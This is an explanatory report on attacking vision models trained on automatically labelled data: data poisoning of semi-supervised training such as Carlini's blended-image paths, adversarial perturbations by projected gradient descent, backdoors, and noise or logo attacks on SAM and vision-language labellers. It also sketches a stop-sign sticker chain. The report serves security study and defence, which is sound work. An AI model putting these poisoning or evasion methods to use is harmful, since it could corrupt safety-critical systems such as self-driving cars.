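# Data poisoning, evasion and man-in-the-middle attacks on computer vision trained on automatically labelled data

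## How are images labelled automatically, and where can an attacker interfere?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects a picture shows, where they are and how they move. Most vision systems learn this from examples. Developers collect images, label each one with the right answer (for instance, the word "car" and a box around the car), and adjust a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. Labelling is the expensive part, because a driving data set can run to hundreds of thousands of frames. According to Muller, Man and colleagues, either human experts label the frames by hand or a learning algorithm does it, "with the hope that the accuracy is good enough".

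An automatic labeller is a model, sensor or rule that assigns labels to training images without a person labelling each one. This saves money, but it also removes the person who might have noticed something odd in an image. For this reason, *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) calls unlabelled training images a tempting target.

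Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model makes the errors an attacker wants. Evasion alters the model's input at inference, when the trained model processes a new image, without changing the model itself. A man-in-the-middle attack, also called interception, alters data on its way to or from the model. These problems are fairly separate when people write the labels, but less so when labelling is automatic, because the automatic labeller also processes images that an outsider may have influenced.

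### The path of one frame

Suppose a car's front camera photographs a junction with a stop sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on such cars, divides the processing of the image in the moving car into four stages. First, the camera captures the scene. The car's computer then filters the raw data, synchronises it with data from the other sensors and sometimes fuses the two. Next, a model detects and classifies the objects. Finally, the system exports a list of objects, with positions, velocities and class labels, to the software that plans the car's motion.

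The car can also save the same frame and send it to the developer's storage. An automatic labeller then draws a box around the sign and labels it "stop sign". A training program uses the frame and its labelled box, among perhaps a million others, to adjust a new model, which the developer installs in cars. Those cars' cameras produce new frames, some of which may end up in the next training set. What the new model learns about the stop sign depends on the labeller's output, so the origin of that output matters a good deal.

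### A large model labels for a small one

Large vision models recognise many kinds of object without special training, but they are slow. A common remedy is to use the large model (the teacher) to label images, then train a small, fast model (the student) on them. A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as the correct label in training.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt, Label, Distill*, give a current example. Their teacher is SAM 3, a large model that accepts a text prompt and returns the matching objects with outlines and confidence scores. They first fine-tuned it on a small human-labelled set: about 5% of the training images, with at least ten examples of every class. They then ran it once over all the remaining images and trained YOLOv11 detectors, the students, on the human labels and pseudo-labels together. The teacher stays behind at deployment. On a small NVIDIA computer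 built for use in machines, the medium-sized student processed 188 frames a second and SAM 3 only 2.9. (The student worked at a lower resolution; at a resolution close to the teacher's it still managed 80.)

The pipeline sorts pseudo-labels by the teacher's confidence:

- It drops detections below 0.25.
- Detections between 0.25 and 0.5 stay in place but carry no weight in training. If the program deleted them, a real but doubtful object would remain in the picture without a label, and the student would learn to treat it as background.
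- Detections above 0.5 count in proportion to their confidence.

An object that the teacher misses altogether gets no such protection, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

On a waste-sorting data set, the medium student scored 51.6 on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures both how well a model finds objects and how accurately it places boxes. The same detector scored 54.1 with human labels on every image and 30.8 with the small labelled set alone. On X-ray images, however, adding pseudo-labels lowered the score from 73.0 to 69.8. The teacher's starting point also matters. Unadapted SAM 3 scored 0.1 on the X-rays, and in a test on the waste images its labels produced a worse student than self-training did (32.7 against 37.9). None of the six data sets comes from a car's camera, so these results are only indirect evidence about driving.

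*Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching* (Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) applies automatic labelling to driving. Its teacher, OWLv2, finds objects from a verbal description, but the researchers report that it sometimes hallucinates objects or misplaces boxes. A YOLOv5 student trained on the raw labels scored 31.12% on KITTI, a standard collection of driving images, by a more lenient measure than the one Yang and colleagues used. Bhaskar and colleagues then trained two students side by side. In each batch, each student passed the other only the boxes on which its own error was smallest, on the theory that networks learn clean, simple patterns before they fit the noise. This filtering raised the score to 46.61%. Adding human labels for a quarter of the data raised it much further, to 77.80%. The theory concerns accidental mistakes, and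 a deliberate mistake repeated consistently across many frames could well look like a clean pattern.

### One sensor labels for another

A label can also come from a second sensor that recorded the same scene. LiDAR, for example, measures distance with laser pulses to capture the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Labels can be transferred from LiDAR to another sensor or the other way. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) detects objects in ordinary camera images, uses the known position and angle of each sensor to convert those detections to three dimensions, and fits boxes to the LiDAR points there. Its refinements raised the detection score on one benchmark from 12.1 to 25.4 out of 100, but the results were still rough. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) uses drone images to label LiDAR scans made on the ground, including the parts of objects hidden from the ground sensor.

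The method depends on aligning the two sensors' data in time and space. *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026) uses bounding boxes from LiDAR to label radar data, but the two sensors scan a given vehicle at different times. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels one metre in a twentieth of a second, so a box copied over unchanged would be in the wrong place. Fitting a continuous path to each vehicle corrects this by giving its position at the moment the radar beam crosses it.

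GPS can also label images in a similar way, since a recorded position and a map are enough to mark a frame as "approaching a junction". In all these cases, an attacker could make the labels wrong without touching the images by altering a clock, a calibration file or a position signal, an option that a picture-based labeller does not offer.

Many real pipelines combine sensors and models. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) feeds synchronised LiDAR and camera data to several detectors, merges their proposals and links them from frame to frame. Agreement among detectors and across frames should catch many isolated mistakes. The resulting labels are then used for training without manual correction.

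### A simulator supplies the answer

A simulator can label its images with almost no extra work. The program places a stop sign at known coordinates before it draws the picture, so it can output the box and the class along with the image. CARLA, a driving simulator whose output Gupta and Passerone reproduce, generates front and rear camera images together with LiDAR and radar data. Such labels are exact for the simulated world, but their weakness is that this world differs from a real street. An attacker can't fool this labeller by holding something up to a camera, and would have to change its code, its scene files or the finished data set.

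### The model in training labels for itself

The last source needs no outside help at all. A developer has a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and the half-trained model guesses the missing labels as training goes on. Teacher and student are then the same network. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, gave the approach a very simple form, which much of the research on poisoned unlabelled data takes as its victim. For each unlabelled image:

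1. The program makes a weakly altered copy. It flips the image left to right half of the time and shifts it by up to 12.5%.
2. The model assigns a probability to every class for that copy.
3. If the highest probability reaches the confidence threshold τ, which Sohn and colleagues set at 0.95 in most of their tests, the winning class becomes the pseudo-label. If not, the image contributes nothing in this round.
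4. The program makes a strongly altered copy of the same image, with heavy distortions and a blanked-out patch, and trains the model to give the pseudo-label for that copy too.

As a formula, with N unlabelled images u in a batch, the training error on them is

ℓᵤ = (1/N) · Σ 1[max q ≥ τ] · H(q̂, p(strong copy of u))

where q holds the model's probabilities for the weak copy, q̂ is the winning class, and p holds the probabilities for the strong copy. The bracket equals 1 if the threshold is met and 0 otherwise. H is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that class. The program adds ℓᵤ to the ordinary error on the labelled images and adjusts the model to reduce the sum.

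In an example batch of two frames, the model gives the weak copy of frame A probabilities of 0.97 for "stop sign", 0.02 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "give way". Since 0.97 exceeds the 0.95 threshold, "stop sign" becomes the pseudo-label. The model gives "stop sign" only 0.60 on the strong copy, so the error is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. Frame B's highest probability is 0.80, so it adds zero error. The average error over both frames is about 0.26. Training raises the 0.60, and if it reached 0.90, frame A's error would fall to about 0.11.

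Suppose frame A actually shows a speed limit sign. Every number in the calculation stays the same, because the rule compares the model's confidence with the threshold and does not use the true label of an unlabelled image.

The method needs both the weak and the strong copy. When Sohn and colleagues used a weak copy in step 4 as well, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. When they used strong copies to guess the labels, training failed early on. A high threshold admits fewer pseudo-labels, but a larger share of them are correct. In their tests, a low threshold lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Few images pass the threshold at the start, but more pass as the model's confidence grows, so an image rejected early on may be used later.

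In 2020, FixMatch used 250 human labels to reach 94.93% accuracy on the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With only one label per class, its median accuracy was 78% when the ten labelled pictures were typical of their classes, but no better than 10%, the level of chance, when they were outliers. The few labels that people write therefore have a large effect on the result, and they deserve closer protection than their number suggests. Some later work takes labels from a separate model instead. Yang and colleagues compared an adapted SAM 3 with EfficientTeacher, a method in which a detector labels images for itself during training. On the waste images, SAM 3 scored 47.95 and EfficientTeacher 34.76. They note that the two methods used different amounts of computation, so the gap may not be due to the methods alone.

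### Where the attacks enter

Gupta and Passerone sort attacks by the part of the system that they touch first, the attack surface. The data surface covers training, test and stored data, along with the channels through which developers collect them. The model surface covers parameters, code and configuration. The input surface covers whatever reaches the system at inference. They place poisoning on the data surface, and evasion and man-in-the-middle attacks on the input surface. Applied to the stop-sign frame, with a labelling stage added, the scheme looks like this:

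| Point on the path | What an attacker could change | Attack | Surface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street, while cars record training data | the scene itself | poisoning | data |
| Upload and storage | frames or label files | poisoning, if in transit by interception | data |
| Labelling | an image, so that the teacher mislabels it | evasion of the teacher, poisoning of the student | the teacher's input, the student's data |
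| Training | parameters or code | tampering with the model | model |
| Street, in front of a finished system | the scene itself | evasion | input |
| Link from camera to model | pixels in transit | man-in-the-middle | input |
| Link from model to planner | the list of objects | man-in-the-middle | none of its own |

The attack classes overlap in the labelling row. The three surfaces describe a system with one model, but a pipeline with a teacher has two, and the same altered picture is an input to the teacher and training data for the student. The classes also overlap at upload, since Gupta and Passerone themselves count interception during data collection among the ways to poison a training set.

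The bottom row fits their scheme badly. They treat outputs as something to protect, and attribute false outputs to evasion or tampering with the model. But an attacker who changes a correct list of objects on its way to the planner has done neither. The wider definition of a man-in-the-middle attack covers this case because it includes data leaving the model.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three kinds of poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning increases errors in general, targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify particular inputs, and backdoors make it give the attacker's chosen answer when a planted pattern appears. The survey also describes how untrusted material can get in when a developer trains from scratch on outside data, fine-tunes a model downloaded from outside, or outsources the training entirely.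 A pipeline with a fine-tuned teacher can combine the first two routes, since both the images and the teacher may come from untrusted sources. The US standards institute NIST published its own scheme in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). According to the OECD's summary, it classifies attacks by type of system, stage of the life cycle, goal, access and knowledge, and lists poisoning and evasion separately.

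The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is often a fraction of one per cent. In a set of one million frames, a rate of 0.1% is 1,000 frames, which a camera recording 10 frames a second produces in 100 seconds. An attack using such a clip might not succeed, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, a developer may keep only some of them, and under a rule like FixMatch a frame has no effect until the model's confidence passes the threshold.

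### How an attacker computes an altered image

Evasion usually works through an adversarial example: an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The standard definition starts from an image x with correct label y and adds a change δ, so that the model receives x + δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as

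maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss (the model's error, as in training) and S for the set of changes that the attacker may make. Training changes θ to make the loss small. The attacker holds θ fixed and changes the picture to make the loss large. If the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.97, the loss is 0.03, and if the altered picture brings that down to 0.10, the loss is 2.3.

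The set S needs a precise size limit, or the attacker could swap in a different picture. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel value change by at most ε in either direction, so the new image looks similar to the original to a human. Other attacks need a different S, such as a sticker on a sign, which changes few pixels by a lot.

To find a good δ, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient tells, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The quickest attack moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, once. A stronger one, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of size α:

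xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gradient of L at xₜ) )

Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value after each step. Suppose a pixel starts at 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 3. If the gradient keeps pointing towards more brightness, the pixel goes to 123, 126 and then 129, which exceeds the limit of 128, so the projection sets it back to 128. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, so a pixel can reverse direction when the other pixels have changed enough. This is an advantage over the single large step, which uses only the first gradient.

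This search is not guaranteed to find the worst possible δ. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse cases might exist. Nine years later, Gupta and Passerone still list gradient-based methods among the main techniques for attackers with full knowledge of the model.

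Full knowledge of the target is a strong assumption. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows everything about the target, including its parameters, and black-box if the attacker has little beyond the model's outputs. Without the parameters, the attacker cannot compute the gradient directly, but can query the model repeatedly and adjust the image according to the outputs. The attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, attack the substitute using its gradients, and try the result on the real target. Cinà and colleagues count such transfer attacks as black-box, although these attacks require partial knowledge of the training data or the model, and note that most black-box poisoning up to 2022 relied on them.

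Teachers complicate this division because a company may keep its student secret and still use a teacher whose parameters anyone can download. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, labelled their images with the published OWLv2 checkpoint. Fine-tuning changes the teacher, though perhaps less than one would expect. Yang and colleagues froze the vision and language backbones of SAM 3 and retrained only the detection head and the class embeddings. An attacker with the original SAM 3 would therefore already have most of the adapted teacher, without any access to the company that uses it.

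## Can unlabelled images make a model learn a wrong answer?

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that adding unlabelled images is enough for targeted poisoning when a model guesses the labels itself during training. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels, which the developer's own program assigns. This kind of training is called semi-supervised learning, and FixMatch is one example.

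The attacker chooses a target image and the wrong label the model should give it, for example a photograph of a truck and the label "bird". Adding the truck alone to the unlabelled images doesn't help, because the model will probably end up labelling it correctly. Carlini's attack, interpolation consistency poisoning, therefore adds a series of images that changes in small steps from a bird to the truck.

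### How a label spreads along the path

The path starts at a source image x′, which the developer has already labelled correctly as a bird. In the basic version of the attack, the attacker must know at least one such image. Every added image is a blend of the source and the target x*:

x_α = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x*

The blend is the bird image at α = 0 and the truck image at α = 1. A pixel with the value 200 in the bird and 40 in the truck becomes 160 at α = 0.25 and 120 at α = 0.5. The images in the middle look like double exposures.

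Ordinary training then does the rest:

1. The model learns the few labelled images first, including the bird.
2. Neural networks usually give similar answers to images that differ only slightly, and training on altered copies strengthens this tendency. The model's confidence in "bird" therefore also rises for the blends closest to the source. (Adversarial examples are the exception.)
3. Once a blend passes the confidence threshold, the program accepts "bird" as its pseudo-label and trains on it.
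4. This raises the confidence on the next blend, which passes the threshold in turn, and so on up to the truck.

For instance, the model might give "bird" a probability of 0.97 on the first blend and 0.91 on the next. With a threshold of 0.95, the program trains the model only on the first. That training might raise the probability for the second blend to 0.96, and the program would then use it too, under the same rule.

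Carlini recorded the model's predictions after every epoch (one pass through the training data) to check that this is what happens. In the FixMatch run he plots, the model at first gave each of the ten classes a probability of about 10% on all the added images. After ten epochs it classified the source correctly. The source's label then spread along the path and reached the target at around epoch 80.

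### Fifty images among 50,000

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% gives the attacker 50. The attacker must decide where on the path to put them. Carlini drew the values of α at random from a density, a function that is higher where more images should fall, and got his best results with

ρ(α) = 1.5 − α

The density is 1.5 at the source and 0.5 at the target, so the images are three times as close together near the source. The area under the function is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 from 0 to 0.5 and 1 from 0 to 1, so on average about 31 of the 50 images fall in the first half of the path and 19 in the second. Neighbouring images are about 1.3% of the path apart near the source and about 4% apart near the target. The pixel that falls from 200 to 40 changes by roughly two levels per step at first and six at the end.

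The choice of density matters most when images are scarce. Carlini tried eleven densities on FixMatch, with eight runs each. With 50 images, the attack succeeded seven times using 1.5 − α and four times using an even spread. It never succeeded using (1 − α)², which puts very few images near the target, because the label usually spread to about α = 0.9 and stopped. With a density that favoured the target, the label often failed to start spreading, but it reached the target whenever it passed α = 0.25. With 250 images, every density succeeded in at least six of its eight runs. Picking the best of eleven densities from eight runs each somewhat overstates how well it works, and the difference between seven and four successes could easily be luck.

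### What the trials measured

The main experiments use the data sets CIFAR-10, SVHN (604,388 images of house numbers) and STL-10 (1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled images). Carlini tested seven training methods and concentrated on the three most accurate, which were FixMatch and the related methods MixMatch and UDA. For most settings he trained only eight models, each with a new random source and target, because one FixMatch run on a graphics processor took 20 hours for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10.

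The table gives the successes out of eight at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, in that order.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MixMatch | 5, 6, 8 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 6, 7 |
| UDA | 5, 7, 8 | 5, 5, 6 | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7, 8, 8 | 7, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 8 |

On average across the settings, the attack succeeded in 67% of runs when 0.1% of the unlabelled images were poisoned, and in 91% when 0.5% were. Carlini compares this with clean-label attacks on ordinary supervised training, which needed to poison about 1% of the labelled data to achieve the same goal. The poisoned models kept their normal accuracy on other images, so a standard accuracy test would not expose the attack. However, Carlini could identify the added images by tracking how predictions changed during training.

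Individual cells of the table are not very reliable. Seven successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 47% and almost 100%. MixMatch on SVHN, with 40 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, appears in two of Carlini's tables, once with four successes and once with six. The 67% figure is more reliable because it comes from 64 runs, but those runs reused the same randomly chosen images, so they are not 64 independent tests.

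In a larger experiment, Carlini paired 40 source images with 40 targets and trained a FixMatch model for each of the 1,600 pairs. To save time, he removed half of the unlabelled images and trained for a quarter of the usual number of epochs, but kept the poisoning rate at 0.1%. The attack succeeded in 51% of cases. The target's true class made little difference, but the wrong label the attack aimed for did. Attacks aiming for "bird" or "cat" succeeded in 85% of cases, and those aiming for "horse" in only 25%. Some sources could poison almost any target, and some targets resisted almost every source. Carlini found no explanation for this and knew no way to identify a good source except by training models. A real attacker gets one attempt and usually can't test sources this way on the victim's data.

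All these trials counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified the exact image that the attacker had inserted at the end of the path. The results are therefore more relevant to an attacker who will later submit the same file than to an attack on a car, whose camera never takes the same picture of a stop sign twice. Training on shifted and distorted copies may make the model misclassify similar photographs too, but the success rates don't measure that.

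### Variations on the attack

To test an attacker who knows none of the labelled images, Carlini first ran the same attack from an arbitrary unlabelled bird. The source and target ended up with the same label, but it was rarely "bird" and most often belonged to neither image. Some blend in the middle had by chance passed the confidence threshold with an arbitrary label, which then spread to both the source and the target.

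To keep the source image's label stable, Carlini connected the image to others by additional paths. The attack then succeeded in 17 of 48 runs at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and in 24 of 48 at 1%. On CIFAR-10, 1% means 500 images, ten times as many as in the basic attack. Carlini reports that the target received a wrong label in every run, though not always the one the attacker wanted. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants a stop sign to be mistaken for something else.

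The double exposures are another weakness, since a reviewer can discard an odd picture without knowing its correct label. Carlini therefore also made the path with a generative adversarial network, a model that turns lists of numbers into realistic images. He found one list that produced an image close to the source and another that produced one close to the target, then moved gradually from the first list to the second. Short stretches of ordinary blending joined the generated images to the real ones at either end. This version of the attack succeeded in nine of ten trials on CIFAR-10, though at a poisoning rate of 1%.

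Developers often start from a model that someone else has already trained. An attacker who has that model's parameters does not have to wait for it to learn the source. The attacker can instead use an adversarial example as the source, by computing a slightly altered version of the truck that the starting model already classifies as a bird. The path between the source and the truck is then very short. Carlini tested this by training a model on half of the unlabelled images, giving its parameters to the attacker and continuing on the other half with 0.1% poison. Eight of ten attacks succeeded. He describes this version as even more effective than the basic one, but the clearer gain was in speed, since the success rate was no higher than the seven in eight of his standard FixMatch test.

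Several other ideas failed:

- Carlini could not calculate the best positions for the images, because the effect of each one depends on which others are present.
- Several paths to the same target worked worse than one path with the same number of images.
- Random noise on the blends was no help. Exact duplicates did more, since the model trains on them twice as often.
- Control over one correctly labelled training image brought no advantage over a well-chosen source.

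Sometimes the label also stopped spreading partway, occasionally as far along as α = 0.9. Carlini does not know why the predictions stopped changing after a certain point in training, which left the last few images with their old label.

### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

Carlini's broadest claim is that more accurate training methods are more vulnerable, so progress in training would make the problem worse. On CIFAR-10, with 250 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against each of the three newer methods. The four older methods were only about 60% accurate, and the attack rarely worked on them. It never worked on Mean Teacher, one of the four, which misclassified half of the test images.

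The old and new methods differ in more than accuracy, so Carlini weakened the newer ones by using a smaller model and fewer training steps. This lowered their accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and the attack succeeded less often. He attributes this to better methods extracting more meaning from the unlabelled images. He concedes that he may have unintentionally fitted the attack to recent methods, but thinks the attack is too simple for that to be likely.

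However, the handicap does not isolate the effect of accuracy. In the run that Carlini plotted, the wrong label took about 80 epochs to reach the target, so a shorter run could end before then, whatever the model's accuracy. The attack also succeeded less often on his 1,600 models, which had less training and data.

The way a method uses its guesses may also matter. Across all the runs in the table, the attack succeeded 67 times out of 72 against FixMatch and 50 out of 72 against MixMatch. FixMatch trains on a single label, such as "bird", as soon as a guess meets the threshold. MixMatch keeps a spread of probabilities and also blends random pairs of training images, either of which could weaken a path.

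Later measurements give the claim mixed support. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) used unlabelled images to plant backdoors in five methods, including FlexMatch, a successor of FixMatch with a separate, changing threshold for each class. On SVHN, the more accurate methods were easier to attack, as in Carlini's results. Three methods with a normal accuracy of 94% to 95% had attack success rates of 84% to 97%, and two with 85% to 88% had rates of about 50%. But on CIFAR-10 the most accurate method, FlexMatch, was no easier to attack than FixMatch. On STL-10 the attack succeeded 86% of the time against MixMatch, the least accurate of the five, and 50% against FlexMatch, which was slightly more accurate. The comparison is rough because the methods had different numbers of labels, the triggers differed in strength, and a backdoor is a different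 attack from Carlini's.

Both sets of results fit a more modest claim, that the model must be good enough to label the attacker's starting images correctly, since otherwise there is no correct label to spread. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that their backdoors usually worked less well for classes the model recognised poorly, though they also worked less well for a few classes it recognised well. Once a model can label the starting images correctly, it is far from clear that more accuracy makes a method easier to poison.

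Labelling more images helps against the attack but doesn't replace a defence. Carlini varied the number of labelled images at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Across the three methods and two data sets, the attack succeeded in 35 of 48 runs with 40 labels, 30 with 250, and 26 with 4,000. His explanation is that a model with more labels has less to infer. Most of the drop came from MixMatch and UDA on CIFAR-10, where successes fell from five in eight runs for each method to one for MixMatch and two for UDA. With FixMatch, the attack succeeded in 14 of 16 runs at both 40 and 4,000 labels.

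### What later work adds

Nobody seems to have repeated Carlini's experiment directly on newer methods, full-size photographs or object detectors. Shejwalkar and colleagues came closest when they tried to use a path of blended images to plant a backdoor. They took ten images of the class that the trigger was meant to produce and blended each one, in ten steps, with a copy of itself that carried a strong trigger. The success rate stayed low, and they suspect that the trigger was too faint in many of the blends to teach the model anything. This is little evidence against Carlini's result, because all the blended images belonged to the desired class, so no label had to spread from one class to another.

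How image size affects the attack remains an open question. STL-10 has the largest images in Carlini's tests, at 96 by 96 pixels, while a high-definition camera frame has more than 200 times as many pixels. Yann, Zhang and Xing (2025), in *SemiOccam*, also report data leakage when STL-10 is used for semi-supervised learning, and they published a version without the duplicate images. Leakage inflates accuracy figures, but its effect on the attack is harder to predict, because a second copy of the target could either keep the correct label or help spread the wrong one.

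Researchers have also attacked contrastive learning, in which a network called an encoder first learns to describe images without labels, typically by giving similar descriptions to altered copies of the same picture. A developer then uses a small labelled set to train a classifier on those descriptions. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) poisons only the first stage, so that several classifiers built on the encoder misclassify chosen inputs at the same time, even if the developer has checked every label. Traffic-sign recognition is among the applications it mentions. The first stage uses no pseudo-labels, so a confidence threshold would not protect it.

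*Phantom* (2024) instead presents an attack that disrupts semi-supervised training as a whole with a small number of manipulated images, and claims it is the first of its kind. Because the attack lowers accuracy on ordinary images, the developer should notice it more easily than a single misclassified truck.

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model keeps learning by adjusting its parameters to each batch of unlabelled images it receives. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that malicious images in a batch can make the model misclassify other, unaltered images in it. This attack poisons the model through the same input that evasion uses. The attacker in that work had extensive access, including to the model's parameters and the other images in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) set more realistic conditions, in which the attacker's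 images come from a separate pool, and measured success by the error on other users' images.

Most of the newer evidence concerns backdoors. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent backdoor attacks on semi-supervised learning have an average success rate of 84.7% without its defence. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls at most about 0.5% of the unlabelled images and knows neither the network's architecture nor the training settings. For object detectors, *SSL-OTA* (2024) reports high success at a poisoning rate of 0.5% when the backdoor enters through the pre-trained encoder. These results suggest that unlabelled data could be a danger beyond small classification tasks, but they don't show that a path of blended images would work there.

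*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes an automatically curated set of 142 million images, selected from 1.2 billion candidates. Poisoning 0.1% of that set would take 142,000 images, all of which would have to survive the selection. Far fewer might be enough if the attack depends on how closely the poisoned images are spaced along the path. Carlini's experiments can't show whether this is so, because they set the amount of poison as a share of each data set.

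The attack also depends on the model updating its predicted labels during training. A fixed teacher, such as the adapted SAM 3 of Yang and colleagues, labels every image once before the student's training begins. It would label each blend by what it detects in the image, so a "bird" label at one end of the path could not spread to the truck at the other. To poison that student, the attacker has to make the teacher give a wrong label.

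## Can the labelling model be deceived?

The labelling model can be deceived, at least in the laboratory. Attacks have caused several models of the kind used as labellers to miss or misname objects, often by changing each pixel only slightly. There is much less evidence on how such errors affect a student model. No published experiment seems to have followed an attack from a separate, fixed teacher through to a student trained on its labels, so that part of the argument is inference.

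The inferred chain is simple. An attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, and a car photographs the sign while collecting training data. The teacher labels it "speed limit" with a confidence of 0.9, the label passes the threshold, and the student trains on it. The same sticker is then both evasion and poisoning. For this to happen:

1. The car must pass the sign, and the developer must keep enough of the frames.
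2. The sticker must work at the distances and angles from which the camera records it, after compression and resizing, and with the developer's prompts, which the attacker may not know.
3. The wrong label must be confident enough to count. In the SAM 3 pipeline of Yang and colleagues, that means more than 0.5.
4. The student must learn the error and repeat it at inference.

If the teacher fails to detect the stop sign, there is no label for the threshold to reject, and the sign is treated as background in training. Hiding an object from the teacher is therefore probably easier than getting a wrong label past the threshold.

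### Noise against Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a predecessor of SAM 3, outlines whatever object a user marks with a point or a box. It outputs a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object, without a class name. An attack on SAM alone can therefore only spoil the outline.

*Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that noise made for one kind of prompt often fails for the other, so the researchers looked for features that matter to both. SAM's encoder turns an image into a stack of feature maps. The researchers set one map at a time to zero, measured how much the mask changed, and picked the five most influential maps for each kind of prompt. They then used twenty gradient steps to create noise that pushed the maps on both lists towards the negative of their normal values.

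An attack counted as a success only if the masks before and after it had an intersection over union below 0.5 with both kinds of prompt. This score is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. If an attack shrinks a 1,000-pixel mask to 400 of its pixels, the score is 0.4, which is low enough to count as a success. Shrinking the mask to 600 pixels would count as a failure, although a box drawn around the smaller mask could still be a poor training label.

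The table gives the success rates in per cent on COCO, VOC and SA-1B, in that order. COCO and VOC are collections of everyday photographs, and SA-1B is SAM's training set. SAM 2 is SAM's successor for video.

| Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) | SAM | SAM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5.7, 6.2, 20.4 | 1.9, 2.2, 12.0 |
| 8 | 15.7, 30.3, 36.2 | 8.5, 18.7, 19.1 |
| 16 | 60.2, 62.9, 75.6 | 32.8, 34.4, 36.9 |

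The faintest noise rarely worked, and even the strongest noise failed against SAM 2 on most images. The attacks were also white-box and altered image files, which is easier than altering a physical street.

However, an attacker may not need the exact teacher. Many specialised models contain SAM's published encoder, sometimes after further training. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed noise from that encoder alone and tested it on such models without using their gradients. The noise moved each image's features away from their normal values and towards the average for 40 images from SAM's training data. The method searched for several effective altered images and used a random blend of them, which made the attack less dependent on the details of one model.

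Qin and colleagues measured success by how far each model's usual score fell. For a model that maps roads from aerial images, recall, the share of real items that a model finds, fell from 67.9% to 20.0%. Grounded SAM finds objects from a verbal description, and its detection score, out of 100, fell from 51.3 to 28.9. An older attack computed on the whole of SAM only lowered Grounded SAM's score to 46.4.

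The experiment doesn't measure poisoning, because these victim models inherited SAM's parameters, whereas a small detector trained on SAM's labels inherits none of them. It does suggest that fine-tuning may not protect a teacher model from attack. This matters for pipelines like that of Yang and colleagues, who left SAM 3's backbones frozen.

SAM 3 has a weakness of its own because it decides whether the named concept is present in the image. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies this decision as a target for universal attacks. The attack in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) lowers the model's estimated probability that objects exist. With text prompts, one universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that works on frames from different videos, reduced the average overlap score of several such models to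 below 5%.

In a labelling run, this attack would mostly cause labels to be missing. If the attacker added the pattern to every frame, the developer would probably notice that the labels had almost vanished. Changes to only a few hundred frames of one kind of sign would be harder to spot. The attacker would need access to the image files, for instance during upload, because the pattern covers the whole picture.

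### Words and logos

A vision-language model processes images and text together, so it can supply the class names that SAM lacks. Such models learn from web pages, where captions often repeat the words visible in the picture. Earlier attacks exploited this by writing the name of a wrong class on an image. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) looked for logos and less obvious words that have the same effect.

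They extracted about 87,000 candidates from a public collection of captioned web images and removed any text that exactly matched a class name. They then pasted the candidates at random places on images of other classes, using only ten images per class, and kept those that most often made the model predict the intended wrong class. They also looked for the best position, which was usually the middle of the top edge. The search requires only the ability to query a model, not access to its gradients. The results included the misspelling "senors" for the class "senior" and brown logos for "brown hair".

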